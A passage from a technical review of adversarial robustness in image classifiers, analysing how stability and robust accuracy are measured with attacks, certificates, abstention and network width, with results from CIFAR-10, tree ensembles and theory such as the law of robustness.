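A certificate is a proof that the predicted label stays the same throughout the ball. Counting certified images can underestimate stability, because a prediction can be stable even when the proof fails, whereas attacks can overestimate it. Suppose an attack changes the prediction on 390 of 1,000 images, and certificates cover 450 of the others. Stability is then between 45 and 61 percent, with 160 images undecided. The two bounds can be combined only if the attack and the certificates apply to the same classifier.

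### Attacking the predicted label

A tester can measure stability and robust accuracy together as follows:

1. Run the network on the unaltered image and record the predicted label.
2. Attack that label by searching the ball for a point where the network gives any other label. With PGD, this means raising the loss computed with the predicted label instead of the true one.
3. Check the label after every step, repeat the search from several random starts, and count the prediction as unstable if the label changes even once.
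4. Compare the recorded label with the true one. Count the image as robust only if the recorded label is correct and the attack never changed it.

Only the last step uses the true label. The first three amount to an ordinary robustness test with the network's own predictions as the labels. If a tester gives AutoAttack those predictions instead of the true labels, the resulting score is therefore the network's stability.

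The comparison in step 4 has to use the label from before the attack. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, 550 were correct and stable, and 90 were wrong and unstable. Suppose the attack corrects 40 of those 90, for example by changing a truck's label from "airplane" to "truck". A tester who looks only at the label after the attack would count these 40 as robust and report a robust accuracy of 59 percent. But the network misclassifies all 40 before the attack, and their labels change under attack, so they are neither correct nor stable. The share of images that are both is still 55 percent, so the reported figures would violate the identity.

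### Why the true label gives the wrong answer

The usual PGD attack raises the loss on the true label, which is the right choice for measuring robust accuracy but can fail badly for stability. Suppose the network gives a picture of a truck these probabilities:

| | Airplane | Truck | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| After an attack on the true label, "truck" | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
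| After an attack on the predicted label, "airplane" | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The attack on "truck" raises the loss from 0.92 to 3.00, as intended, but it makes the network more confident in "airplane". The predicted label therefore doesn't change, and the tester records a stable error. The attack on "airplane" pushes the image across the nearby boundary, which shows that the prediction was unstable.

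Robust accuracy is the same under both attacks. If the network classifies an image correctly, the predicted label is the true label, so the attacks are identical. If it misclassifies the image, the image counts as a failure under either attack. The problem affects only the count of stable errors, so it can inflate stability by at most the natural error.

That can still be enough to mislead a researcher who compares networks. If an attack on the true label leaves every mistake in place, measured stability equals

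$$R + (1 - A),$$

where $R$ is robust accuracy and $A$ is natural accuracy. Take two networks with a robust accuracy of 55 percent and no stable errors, so that their true stability is also 55 percent. If one has a natural accuracy of 85 percent and the other 80 percent, their measured stability will be 70 and 75 percent. The less accurate network looks more stable only because it makes more mistakes, and the researcher sees a trade-off that doesn't exist.

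### Mistakes that a perturbation corrects

How often this happens depends on how many of a network's mistakes are stable. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) provide direct evidence in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* by reversing the usual attack. They start from an image that the network misclassifies and use PGD to lower the loss on the true label, searching the ball for a point that the network classifies correctly. They call such a point a hypocritical example.

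The security concern was that someone who wants a bad network to pass a test before it goes into use could secretly perturb the test images to hide its mistakes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with 90 percent noisy labels had a natural accuracy of 9.8 percent, no better than guessing, but scored 100 percent on images perturbed in its favour.

Each hypocritical example also proves that a wrong prediction is unstable, since the label changes from the wrong one to the right one. Tao and colleagues state the connection as a theorem. In the notation used here, it is

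$$1 - S = (A - R) + (1 - A)\,\Pr(\text{unstable} \mid \text{wrong}),$$

where $S$ is stability, and the last probability is at least the share of mistakes that a perturbation can correct. It can be higher, because a perturbation may also change one wrong label to another.

If $F$ is accuracy on the favourably perturbed images, the attack leaves a share $1-F$ of the test set misclassified. Stable errors can't exceed that share, so stability is at most $R + (1-F)$. The first three columns of figures below are results for ResNet-18 networks with an epsilon of 8/255. The last three are calculated from them.

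| Dataset and training | $A$ | $R$ | $F$ | Mistakes corrected | Highest possible stability | Stability if every mistake counted as stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 84.1% | 52.0% | 96.9% | 81% | 55.1% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 81.1% | 53.3% | 95.2% | 75% | 58.2% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 59.2% | 28.2% | 84.9% | 63% | 43.3% | 69.0% |
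| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 57.3% | 30.0% | 82.9% | 60% | 47.1% | 72.7% |

On CIFAR-10, at least three quarters of the mistakes are unstable even after adversarial training, so counting every mistake as stable would overstate stability by 13 to 14 points or more. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the networks make more mistakes, and the overstatement would be about 26 points.

Tao and colleagues also tried to push misclassified images towards one fixed class at a time, whether or not that class was right. This worked much less often than pushing each image towards its true class, especially on datasets with many classes. So when a network misclassifies an image, the true class is often one of the easiest to reach. An attack on the true label pushes the image away from that class, which is probably why it would miss so many unstable mistakes.

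This casts doubt on published stability figures. Wu and colleagues' figures imply that 87 percent of one TRADES network's mistakes were stable, but based on the table above, at most about 25 percent could have been stable for a smaller network trained the same way. Wu and colleagues don't state which label their attack used, but if it was the true label, that would explain most of the difference.

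The CIFAR-10 results also show that correct predictions are much more stable than wrong ones. The attack failed to change about 66 percent of the TRADES network's correct predictions, but at most 25 percent of its wrong ones were stable. Multiplying natural accuracy by stability would therefore underestimate this network's robust accuracy.

Giving stability more weight in training seems to make mistakes harder to correct. When Tao and colleagues varied the TRADES weight between 0 and 100, a larger weight raised natural error and lowered the share of mistakes that a perturbation could correct. They found the same pattern with a variant of TRADES that uses hypocritical examples in its stability term. Some of the stability gained with a larger weight may therefore come from wrong predictions that no longer change, which does not improve robust accuracy.

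### What a certificate proves

One kind of certificate relies on a limit to how fast the network's outputs can change. Suppose no logit can change by more than $L$ for each unit of distance that the input moves. Inside a ball of radius epsilon, the highest logit can fall by at most $L\epsilon$ and any other can rise by at most $L\epsilon$. The prediction is therefore stable if the highest logit leads every other by more than

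$$2L\epsilon.$$

With $L = 10$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the required lead is 0.63. A prediction is certified if the top two logits are 3.0 and 2.2, but not if they are 3.0 and 2.5, although it may well be stable in that case too.

The limit $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, has to hold at every point of the ball. Multiplying the limits for each layer of a network gives a valid value, but it is often far above the true maximum, so few predictions can be certified as stable. Searching for the steepest point can instead give a value that is too low. Wu and colleagues, for example, took the largest gradient of the loss among ten attack steps. This is useful for comparing networks, but it can't certify predictions, because the loss may be steeper at a point the search didn't reach.

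Some networks have a small Lipschitz constant by design. Tao and colleagues tested one such type, the l-infinity-dist net, and could guarantee for nearly half of its mistakes that no perturbation in the ball would correct them. This guarantee is weaker than stability, since a perturbation might still change one wrong label to another.

Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies that Carmon and colleagues used, works with any network. But it certifies the smoothed classifier that takes the vote, not the network itself. A small shift of the original image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a label with a large majority keeps it. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

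$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, $p$ is a lower bound above one half on the probability of the winning label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If $\sigma$ is 0.25, a $p$ of 90 percent gives a radius of 0.32, and 99 percent gives 0.58. The tester estimates $p$ from a sample of noisy copies.

Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers by at most 2/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of at most 0.43. Certifying stability against changes of that length with $\sigma = 0.25$ requires a $p$ of about 96 percent. If each number can change by 8/255, the length can reach 1.74. With the same $\sigma$, even if all of 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, the tester could certify a radius of only about 0.95 with 99.9 percent confidence. More noise would increase the radius but also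 make the images harder to classify.

Neither certificate uses the true label, so both can certify a wrong prediction, such as a truck classified as an airplane at every point of the ball. Certified accuracy also requires the prediction to be correct. For the smoothed classifier that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra images, certified accuracy at 2/255 was 16.9 percentage points below natural accuracy. This difference is the share of images that the classifier labeled correctly but without a certificate. Some of those predictions may still be stable, so the difference is an upper bound on boundary error.

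### Exact answers for decision trees

For some classifiers, a program can determine stability exactly. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether feature 1 is greater than 10, and each sequence of results leads to a leaf with a label. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, so a program can calculate the smallest change that would move an input into it. The tree's prediction is stable if all the leaves the attacker can move the input into have the same label.

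Ensembles, in which many trees vote, are harder to check. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees and an input whose first feature is 11. An attacker who can change this value by 2 can fool the first tree by lowering it below 10 or the second by raising it above 12, but can't do both at once, so two of the three trees always vote correctly. In general, a program has to work out which attacks are compatible, and this problem is NP-complete.

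Calzavara and colleagues avoid the difficulty by restricting the ensemble. If two trees test the same feature, their thresholds for it must differ by more than twice the attacker's maximum change. The attacker therefore cannot push one feature across thresholds in two trees, so attacks on different trees change different features and don't interfere. To check an input, the program finds the smallest change that makes each tree vote against the ensemble's prediction, then combines the smallest of these changes that would create a new majority. In the l-infinity norm, a combined change is only as large as its largest part, so the prediction is unstable exactly when the attacker can make a majority of the trees, each attacked separately, vote against it.

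The program first compares the ensemble's prediction with the true label and runs the stability check only if they match. Running the check on every input, using the predicted label, would measure stability over all inputs, but the paper reports only accuracy and robust accuracy.

The researchers build such ensembles by training an ordinary random forest, selecting trees from it, and moving thresholds that are too close together. They tested the method on handwritten 2s and 6s from MNIST, on T-shirts and dresses from Fashion-MNIST, and on datasets for detecting malware (REWEMA) and web spam. The table shows results for 101 trees and the largest perturbation tested on each dataset.

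| Dataset | Ordinary forest: natural / robust accuracy | Restricted ensemble: natural / robust accuracy | Boundary error, ordinary to restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% / 62–72% | 99% / 94% | 27–37% to 5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 96% / 50–52% | 92% / 89% | 44–46% to 3% |
| REWEMA | 98% / 78% | 88% / 88% | 20% to 0% |
| Webspam | 94% / 81% | 85% / 82% | 13% to 3% |

The ranges come from SILVA, an existing program for verifying ordinary forests, which couldn't decide every input within its limit of one second.

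Boundary error fell sharply on all four datasets, but the effect on robust accuracy also depended on natural error. On MNIST, natural error didn't change, so robust accuracy rose by as much as boundary error fell. On Webspam, natural error rose by 9 points, which cancelled nearly all of the 10-point fall in boundary error. The REWEMA ensemble had almost no unstable correct predictions left, so making it more robust would require making it more accurate.

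Checking the forest with restricted thresholds on the MNIST test set took 129 seconds and 0.03 gigabytes of memory. For an ordinary forest of the same size, SILVA took 14,448 seconds and 64 gigabytes, and it left 190 of about 4,200 images undecided. Even with ten minutes for each image, 166 were still undecided. The speed comes from the restriction on the thresholds, so it isn't available for forests already trained in the usual way.

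### Refusing to answer when a prediction is unstable

Stability doesn't depend on the true label, so a system can check it while in use, when nobody knows the right answer. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) gives the example of an insurer that uses a classifier to decide who can buy a policy. If a rejected customer complains, the insurer may want to show that slightly different data wouldn't have changed the decision. It could also check every decision in advance and send the unstable ones to a human. However, a stable rejection can still be wrong, and this check can't detect that.

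The insurer is mainly worried about measurement errors and other accidents, not attackers. For such cases, Scher and Trügler argue that the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction is the wrong measure, because an accident may be very unlikely to change the input in that particular way. They instead sample many realistic perturbations to estimate the probability that one changes the prediction. This works only when the input has few features.

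*Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) proposes defending against adversarial attacks with a classifier that can abstain. The baseline method runs its own attack on each input to try to change the predicted label. If the attack succeeds within a chosen distance, the classifier abstains.

The results of Tao and colleagues give a rough idea of what this would do on CIFAR-10. Suppose a system uses their TRADES network and abstains whenever an attack that targets each of the other nine classes in turn can change the prediction within 8/255. It would withhold wrong answers on at least 14 percent of images and correct answers on 28 percent, or about two correct answers for every mistake. At most 8 percent of its remaining answers would be wrong, compared with 19 percent without the check. With their ordinary network, which has no stable predictions at this epsilon, the system would never answer.

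These figures are for unaltered images, but an attacker can also perturb an image before the system sees it. The attacker then has to push the image far enough past the decision boundary that the new, wrong label passes the check. Laidlaw and Feizi express this with a signed margin, which is the distance from an input to the nearest change of label, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. Let $F_\Gamma(t)$ be the share of inputs whose signed margin is below $t$, and let $\gamma^*$ be the distance within which the system checks for a change. Their Theorem 1 states that

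$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{natural error} &= F_\Gamma(\gamma^*) \\
\text{adversarial error} &\le F_\Gamma(\epsilon - \gamma^*).
\end{aligned}
$$

Natural error here counts abstentions on unaltered inputs as errors. Adversarial error is the share of inputs for which some perturbation makes the model answer wrongly instead of abstaining.

Suppose the attacker can change an image by up to eight brightness levels. If the system checks for other labels within three levels of its input, the attacker has five levels to reach the boundary and needs the other three to get clear of it, so correctly classified images more than five levels from the boundary are safe. If the system checks eight levels, the attacker can succeed only on images that the network already misclassifies, because the check around any perturbed version of a correctly classified image includes the original, which has the correct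 label. With a check of 12 levels, the attacker can succeed only on fairly stable mistakes, meaning images more than four levels inside the wrong region.

A wider check reduces one kind of error but increases another, as Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove for two classes in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*. If the classifier's decision boundary stays fixed, enlarging the region where it abstains lowers adversarial error and raises natural error, however the designer chooses the region. This follows largely from the definitions, which count an abstention as an error on unaltered inputs but not on perturbed ones. Al Makdah and colleagues point out that the added natural error consists of extra abstentions, not wrong answers.

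The theorem doesn't apply when the designer also changes the classifier. Laidlaw and Feizi also trained networks to classify and abstain at the same time, with "no answer" as an additional class. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these networks had lower natural and adversarial error than the baseline. They also take less computation to run, since the baseline needs a new attack for every input. The baseline may also answer when it should abstain, because its attack can miss a nearby input that the classifier labels differently. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds only if the attack never misses such an input.

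## Controlled experiments on network width and regularization

Researchers usually trained wide networks for robustness, partly because Mądry and colleagues had argued that a decision boundary has to bend more to avoid every norm ball. Wu and colleagues checked whether extra width improves both terms of the training loss. Under TRADES with a weight of 6, a wide network had a lower natural loss but a higher stability term than a narrow one. They then measured natural accuracy, stability and robust accuracy over a grid of widths and weights.

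### Three widths and six weights

In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained WideResNet-34s, image networks with 34 layers, on CIFAR-10. The widen factor multiplies the number of channels, or feature maps, in each layer. They used widen factors of 1, 5 and 10 and TRADES weights of 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21, and repeated each experiment three times. Training lasted 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and after the 75th they halved the learning rate every epoch to limit overfitting. They tested the networks with a 20-step PGD attack with an epsilon of 8/255.

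The table gives the averages for three of the six weights.

| Weight | Width | Natural accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 6 | 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 6 | 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 12 | 1 | 72.29% | 73.33% | 47.87% |
| 12 | 5 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 12 | 10 | 83.59% | 70.18% | 55.98% |
| 18 | 1 | 70.13% | 74.63% | 47.02% |
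| 18 | 5 | 79.97% | 73.77% | 55.43% |
| 18 | 10 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

Wider networks had higher natural accuracy and lower measured stability at every weight, including the three left out here. Increasing the weight raised stability and lowered natural accuracy at every width. Robust accuracy peaked at a weight of 9 for width 1, 12 for width 5 and 18 for width 10.

The first two peaks are shallow. At width 5, every weight from 9 to 21 came within 0.3 points of the best result, and at width 1, every weight from 6 to 12 came within 0.2. The usual weight of 6 fell well short of the best result only at width 10, by about 2.25 points. According to Wu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues had tuned that weight on a smaller network and then used it on a wide one.

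### What extra stability costs at each width

Wu and colleagues recommend a larger regularization weight for wide networks to counteract their lower stability. Splitting robust error into natural and boundary error suggests another reason for the larger weight. The next table shows what happens when the weight rises from 6 to 18, using values calculated by subtraction from the published averages.

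| Width | Fall in boundary error | Rise in natural error | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 points | 6.1 points | −0.8 points |
| 5 | 5.5 points | 4.5 points | +1.0 points |
| 10 | 4.9 points | 2.7 points | +2.3 points |

The larger weight reduces boundary error by about the same amount at every width, but the increase in natural error varies much more. Removing one point of boundary error adds 1.15 points of natural error at width 1 but only 0.54 at width 10. The same weight can therefore raise a wide network's robust accuracy and lower a narrow one's, even if the wide network was no less stable to begin with. This fits the argument of Mądry and colleagues about capacity, although three widths on one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule.

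### Why measured stability falls with width

At a regularization weight of 6, stability fell by 2.1 points between width 1 and width 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations. Whether this conclusion follows depends on which predictions became unstable.

They don't report stability separately for correct and wrong predictions, but both can be worked out from their three averages. Robust accuracy divided by natural accuracy gives stability among correct predictions, and stability minus robust accuracy gives the share of stable errors. The table includes standard adversarial training, which corresponds to a weight of 1 in their general loss.

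| Training | Width | Stability among correct predictions | Stable errors, share of all images | Share of mistakes counted as stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, weight 6 | 1 | 62.7% | 21.5% | 91% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 5 | 64.5% | 13.8% | 89% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 10 | 63.8% | 13.1% | 87% |
| Standard, weight 1 | 1 | 62.1% | 18.5% | 81% |
| Standard, weight 1 | 5 | 59.3% | 11.4% | 80% |
| Standard, weight 1 | 10 | 58.5% | 11.5% | 80% |

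Under TRADES, the widest network's correct predictions were slightly more stable than the narrowest network's at all six regularization weights. From width 1 to width 10, the share of robust images rose by 6.4 points, while the share of stable errors fell by 8.5 points. Overall stability therefore fell only because there were fewer stable errors, which don't count toward robust accuracy.

Most of this drop in stability comes from a change in the mix of predictions. In these data, mistakes count as stable far more often than correct predictions do, so making fewer mistakes in itself lowers measured stability. Using the average of the two networks' rates, moving 8.6 percent of the images from wrong to correct lowers stability by an estimated 2.2 points. In the network with fewer mistakes, correct predictions are more stable, which adds 0.9 points, and the remaining mistakes are less stable,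 which subtracts 0.8, giving the total drop of 2.1 points.

Under standard adversarial training, stability fell by 4.9 points between width 1 and width 10, but by the same calculation, only 1.7 of those points come from the change in the mix of correct and incorrect predictions. Another 2.9 come from correct predictions becoming less stable on average, and 0.3 from incorrect ones doing the same. Stability among correct predictions depends only on natural and robust accuracy, so the 2.9-point fall holds regardless of how the attack treated the incorrect predictions.

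Even so, the extra width may not have destabilized any individual prediction between width 1 and width 5. Natural accuracy rose by 8.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.9, which could happen if every robust image stayed robust and most of the newly correct images were close to the decision boundary. The evidence of destabilization is stronger between width 5 and width 10. At a weight of 1.25, natural accuracy rose by 1.5 points while robust accuracy fell by 1.1, so the wider network lost more robust images than it gained.

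### If most of the mistakes are unstable

The TRADES figures in the last column of that table are far above 25 percent, the upper limit implied by Tao and colleagues' results for a smaller TRADES network. This could mean that Wu and colleagues attacked the true label instead of the predicted one.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues strengthens the suspicion. They trained a network of width 10 with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a method that perturbs the network's weights as well as its input images during training. With a regularization weight of 6, the network had 84.82 percent natural accuracy, 59.01 percent robust accuracy and 73.95 percent stability. Stability would have been 74.19 percent if the attack had changed none of the network's mistakes, so the attack left 98 percent of them unchanged.

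If the TRADES figures count too many stable mistakes, stability may not fall with width at all. Let $q$ be the share of mistakes that are truly stable, and suppose it is the same at both widths. At a weight of 6, stability in percent would be

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{width 1:} \quad & 47.81 + 23.74\,q \\
\text{width 10:} \quad & 54.18 + 15.10\,q.
\end{aligned}
$$

The two networks are equally stable when $q$ is about 74 percent, and the wide network is more stable when $q$ is lower. With $q$ at 25 percent, stability would be 53.7 percent at width 1, 58.3 percent at width 5 and 58.0 percent at width 10. This would reverse the published trend between the narrowest network and the other two.

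For standard adversarial training, the two widths have equal stability when $q$ is 26 percent. By the figures of Tao and colleagues, $q$ is at most 19 percent for a smaller network trained with PGD. At 19 percent, all three widths would have a stability between 52 and 54 percent. These are only illustrations, since $q$ may vary with width and architecture. Repeating the test with an attack on each network's predicted labels would give the actual figures.

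The same uncertainty affects the trade-off between natural accuracy and stability. At width 1, raising the weight from 6 to 18 increased measured stability by 5.3 points, but with a constant $q$ of 25 percent, the increase would be only 0.7 points. At width 10, the measured increase was 4.8 points and would still be 2.9 with the same constant $q$, because robust accuracy itself rose.

### Larger weights in standard adversarial training

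Wu and colleagues also raised the weight in standard adversarial training from 1 to 2. Early in training, the attack sometimes fails and finds a point with a lower loss than the original image, so they set any negative change in loss to zero.

Robust accuracy peaked at 49.24 percent for width 1 with a weight of 1.25, at 54.36 percent for width 5 with a weight of 1.75, and at 55.78 percent for width 10 with a weight of 2. Since 2 was the largest weight tested, the best weight for width 10 could be higher.

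That last result looks odd compared with the others. Raising the weight from 1.75 to 2 at width 10 increased robust accuracy by 2.1 points, but natural accuracy and stability both changed by about 0.1 or less. If all three averages are right, the share of mistakes counted as stable must have dropped from 83 to 68 percent, while for every other combination of width and weight it is between 77 and 84 percent. The identity allows such a drop, so this doesn't prove there was an error. But without that result, the widest network would do no better than the width-5 network, so that run needs to be repeated before it can support using a larger weight in standard adversarial training.

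### Other attacks, datasets and networks

In the main table, the TRADES network of width 10 was 0.27 points less robust under PGD than the one of width 5 at a weight of 6. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs at width 10. Wu and colleagues also tested the networks with FAB, Square Attack and the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack. The table gives robust accuracy under each.

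| Attack | Width 5, weight 6 | Width 10, weight 6 | Width 10, weight 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.50% | 54.23% | 56.29% |
| C&W | 53.14% | 54.02% | 54.57% |
| FAB | 52.13% | 52.68% | 54.06% |
| Square | 56.79% | 57.64% | 58.04% |

At a regularization weight of 6, the wider network had lower robust accuracy only under PGD. Under FAB, the strongest of these attacks, its accuracy was half a percentage point higher. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that extra width reduces robust accuracy under TRADES, even without retuning.

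Tripling the regularization weight helps the widest network under all four attacks. The gain is largest under PGD, at 2.1 points, compared with 1.4 under FAB, 0.6 under C&W and 0.4 under Square Attack. Testing only with PGD would therefore overestimate the benefit.

On CIFAR-100, the best weights among 6, 12 and 18 were again larger for wider networks. At width 10, raising the weight from 6 to 18 increased robust accuracy under PGD from 30.48 to 32.98 percent. The pattern was weaker for DenseNet-BC-40, a 40-layer network in which each layer adds a fixed number of channels, called the growth rate. With a growth rate of 12, the best weight was 6. With a growth rate of 64, it was 12, but the better weight raised robust accuracy under PGD by only 0.34 points. Wu and colleagues report robust accuracy for these networks without natural accuracy or stability, so the results test the advice about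 weights but not the explanation for it.

The AWP experiment covers a single width. Robust accuracy was 59.01 percent at a regularization weight of 6, 59.34 at 12, and 58.72 at 18. The gain of a third of a point at a weight of 12 came with a 3.6-point drop in natural accuracy, a tradeoff few users would accept.

They also trained two 50-layer networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, using a fast form of adversarial training with a one-step attack. Both used a weight of 1.

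| Network | Top-5 natural accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-1 | 53.24% | 72.29% | 38.34% |
| WideResNet-50-2, twice as wide | 66.67% | 70.10% | 51.65% |

On ImageNet, stability fell by about 2 points with width, as on CIFAR-10, but robust accuracy rose by 13 points. Natural accuracy uses the top-5 rule, and the paper doesn't say which rule it uses for robust accuracy and stability. If the rules differ, dividing robust accuracy by natural accuracy would not give stability among correct predictions, so the ImageNet results can't show whether the lost stability came from misclassified examples.

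### The argument from the slope of the loss

To explain the lower measured stability of wide networks, Wu and colleagues look at how steeply the loss can rise around an image. Let $L$ be the largest value, anywhere in the ball, of the sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient. No entry of the image can change by more than epsilon, so

$$\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \big[\mathcal{L}(x',y) - \mathcal{L}(x,y)\big] \ \le\ \epsilon L.$$

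The left side is the robust regularization term of their general loss. Their estimates of $L$ during training were generally larger in wider networks.

The inequality can be very loose. In the paper's plots, $L$ rises above 300. With an epsilon of 8/255, the inequality would then allow the loss to increase by more than 9, but the plotted stability term stays below 0.5.

Their Lemma 4.2 relates the slope to width. It concerns a fully connected network with $H$ layers of $m$ units each, in which every unit receives input from all units in the layer before. The first and last layers keep their random starting weights, and training can move each of the others only a distance of $R/\sqrt m$. This setting comes from the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which treats very wide networks as nearly linear in their weights when training hardly moves them. Under these conditions, with high probability,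 the Euclidean length of the loss gradient at every point of a small ball is

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)\|_2 = O\big(\sqrt{mH}\big).$$

The proof has four steps:

1. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, multiplied by the gradient of that output. The first factor is at most a constant.
2. The second factor is a product of the network's weight matrices and of diagonal matrices that record which units are active. Compare it with the same product for the starting weights and the original image.
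3. An earlier result by Ruiqi Gao and colleagues bounds the starting product by a multiple of $\sqrt{mH}$.
4. Another of their results bounds the difference between the two products. If training and the attack both cause only tiny changes, this difference is no larger than the starting product, so the total is still of order $\sqrt{mH}$.

A network ten times as wide therefore has an upper bound about three times as high. But the changes in step 4 have to be extremely small:

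$$\frac{R}{\sqrt m} + \epsilon \ \le\ \frac{c}{H^6(\log m)^3},$$

where $c$ is a small constant. For 34 layers of 640 units (640 is the number of channels in the widest layers of a WideResNet-34-10), the right side is $c$ divided by about 400 billion. The epsilon here is a Euclidean distance, and the perturbations in the CIFAR-10 experiment can have a Euclidean length of 1.74. The lemma doesn't describe those networks or those attacks.

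Even if it did, it would not prove that stability falls with width. An upper bound can grow while the gradient stays the same or shrinks. A steeper loss doesn't have to change more labels either, because the scores of different classes may also be further apart. For example, doubling every logit doubles its slope but leaves the predicted labels throughout the ball, and therefore stability, unchanged. Wu and colleagues also claim that stability worsens with width at a fixed regularization weight, but that weight doesn't appear in the lemma.

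### A bound that stops growing

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, reached a different conclusion about very wide networks. They also use the name "perturbation stability", but for a quantity that is larger when a network is less stable:

$$\mathscr{P}(f,\epsilon) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x f(x)^\top (x-\hat x)\big\|_2$$

Here $\hat x$ is a random point in a Euclidean ball around $x$, and the average is also taken over the network's random initial weights. "Average sensitivity" would be a better name, since the quantity estimates how much the network's outputs change under a random perturbation.

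For networks that stay close to their starting weights, Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on this sensitivity. With the starting weights common in kernel theory, it is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\mathscr{P}(f,\epsilon)}{\epsilon} \ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{o}}\; e^{-m/L^3} + 1,$$

where $L$ is now the number of layers, $m$ the width and $o$ the number of outputs. The square root grows with width, but the exponential shrinks faster once the network is wide enough. With ten layers and ten outputs, the bound is about 137 at a width of 500, where it peaks. It is about 6 at a width of 5,000 and 1.05 at 10,000. Expressed in the same terms, the result of Wu and colleagues would keep growing with the square root of the width.

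The effect of depth depends on how the weights are initialized. The bound falls exponentially with depth under the scheme of Yann LeCun and colleagues, but rises as a power of the depth under that of Kaiming He and colleagues. The smaller bound is an advantage of LeCun's scheme, but the signal loses half its energy in every layer, which makes deep networks hard to train.

Zhu and colleagues also studied training in which the weights start very small and therefore move far from their starting values. Early in training, their bound for a two-layer network falls steadily as width increases.

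Their experiments on MNIST agreed with the theory. They trained fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384. In networks that stayed close to their starting weights, sensitivity first rose and then fell as width increased, at every depth. Sensitivity only fell with width in two-layer networks with very small starting weights.

None of this measures stability under attack. If a single output is nearly linear around an image with 3,072 numbers, a random perturbation typically changes it about 55 times less than the worst perturbation of the same length. Zhu and colleagues also trained their networks without attacks. Their results still undermine the claim that kernel theory predicts ever steeper networks as width increases, because a more careful bound in a similar setting levels off.

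### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), proved that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. Suppose there are $n$ training inputs with $d$ numbers each and a model with $p$ parameters. With high probability, any such model that fits the labels more closely than their noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

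$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The Lipschitz constant here is the largest slope of the model's output anywhere.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) lists three assumptions behind the theorem. The labels contain some noise that the inputs can't explain, a small change in the parameters changes the model's output only slightly, and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that a smooth function of many variables is almost constant on most inputs:

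$$\Pr\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(x)| \ge t\big) \ \le\ 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big),$$

where $L$ is the function's Lipschitz constant and $c$ depends on the distribution of the inputs.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see if the labels are random zeros and ones:

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$. By isoperimetry, either the region where it outputs 0 or the region where it outputs 1 has a probability below about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
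2. To fit the labels, about half the training inputs would have to fall in that tiny region. The probability of this is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. After rounding the parameters, a model with $p$ of them can represent roughly $e^p$ different functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about $e^{p - nd/L^2}$, which is negligible unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

Solving for $L$ gives the law. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so the minimum slope would be about 12 with a million parameters and 1.2 with 100 million. Making each layer ten times as wide multiplies the number of parameters by about 100, which divides this minimum by about 10.

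The law is compatible with the argument from the slope of the loss. Bubeck and Sellke give a lower bound on the slope that falls with width, while Lemma 4.2 gives an upper bound that rises with it, so the actual slope of a wide network may lie anywhere between them. Only a wide network can fit noisy data smoothly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the smooth solution.

Applying the law to photographs also requires isoperimetry, which nobody can verify from a sample of images. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that Hoeffding's inequality, a general rule for bounded random quantities, already limits how far a function strays from its average, and that isoperimetry gives a stronger limit only when the Lipschitz constant is below $\sqrt{d/c}$. That threshold is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images if $c$ is 1. The theorem also concerns the slope of a model fitted to numerical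 labels, so a lower minimum slope doesn't directly imply a larger share of stable predictions.

### Width Adjusted Regularization

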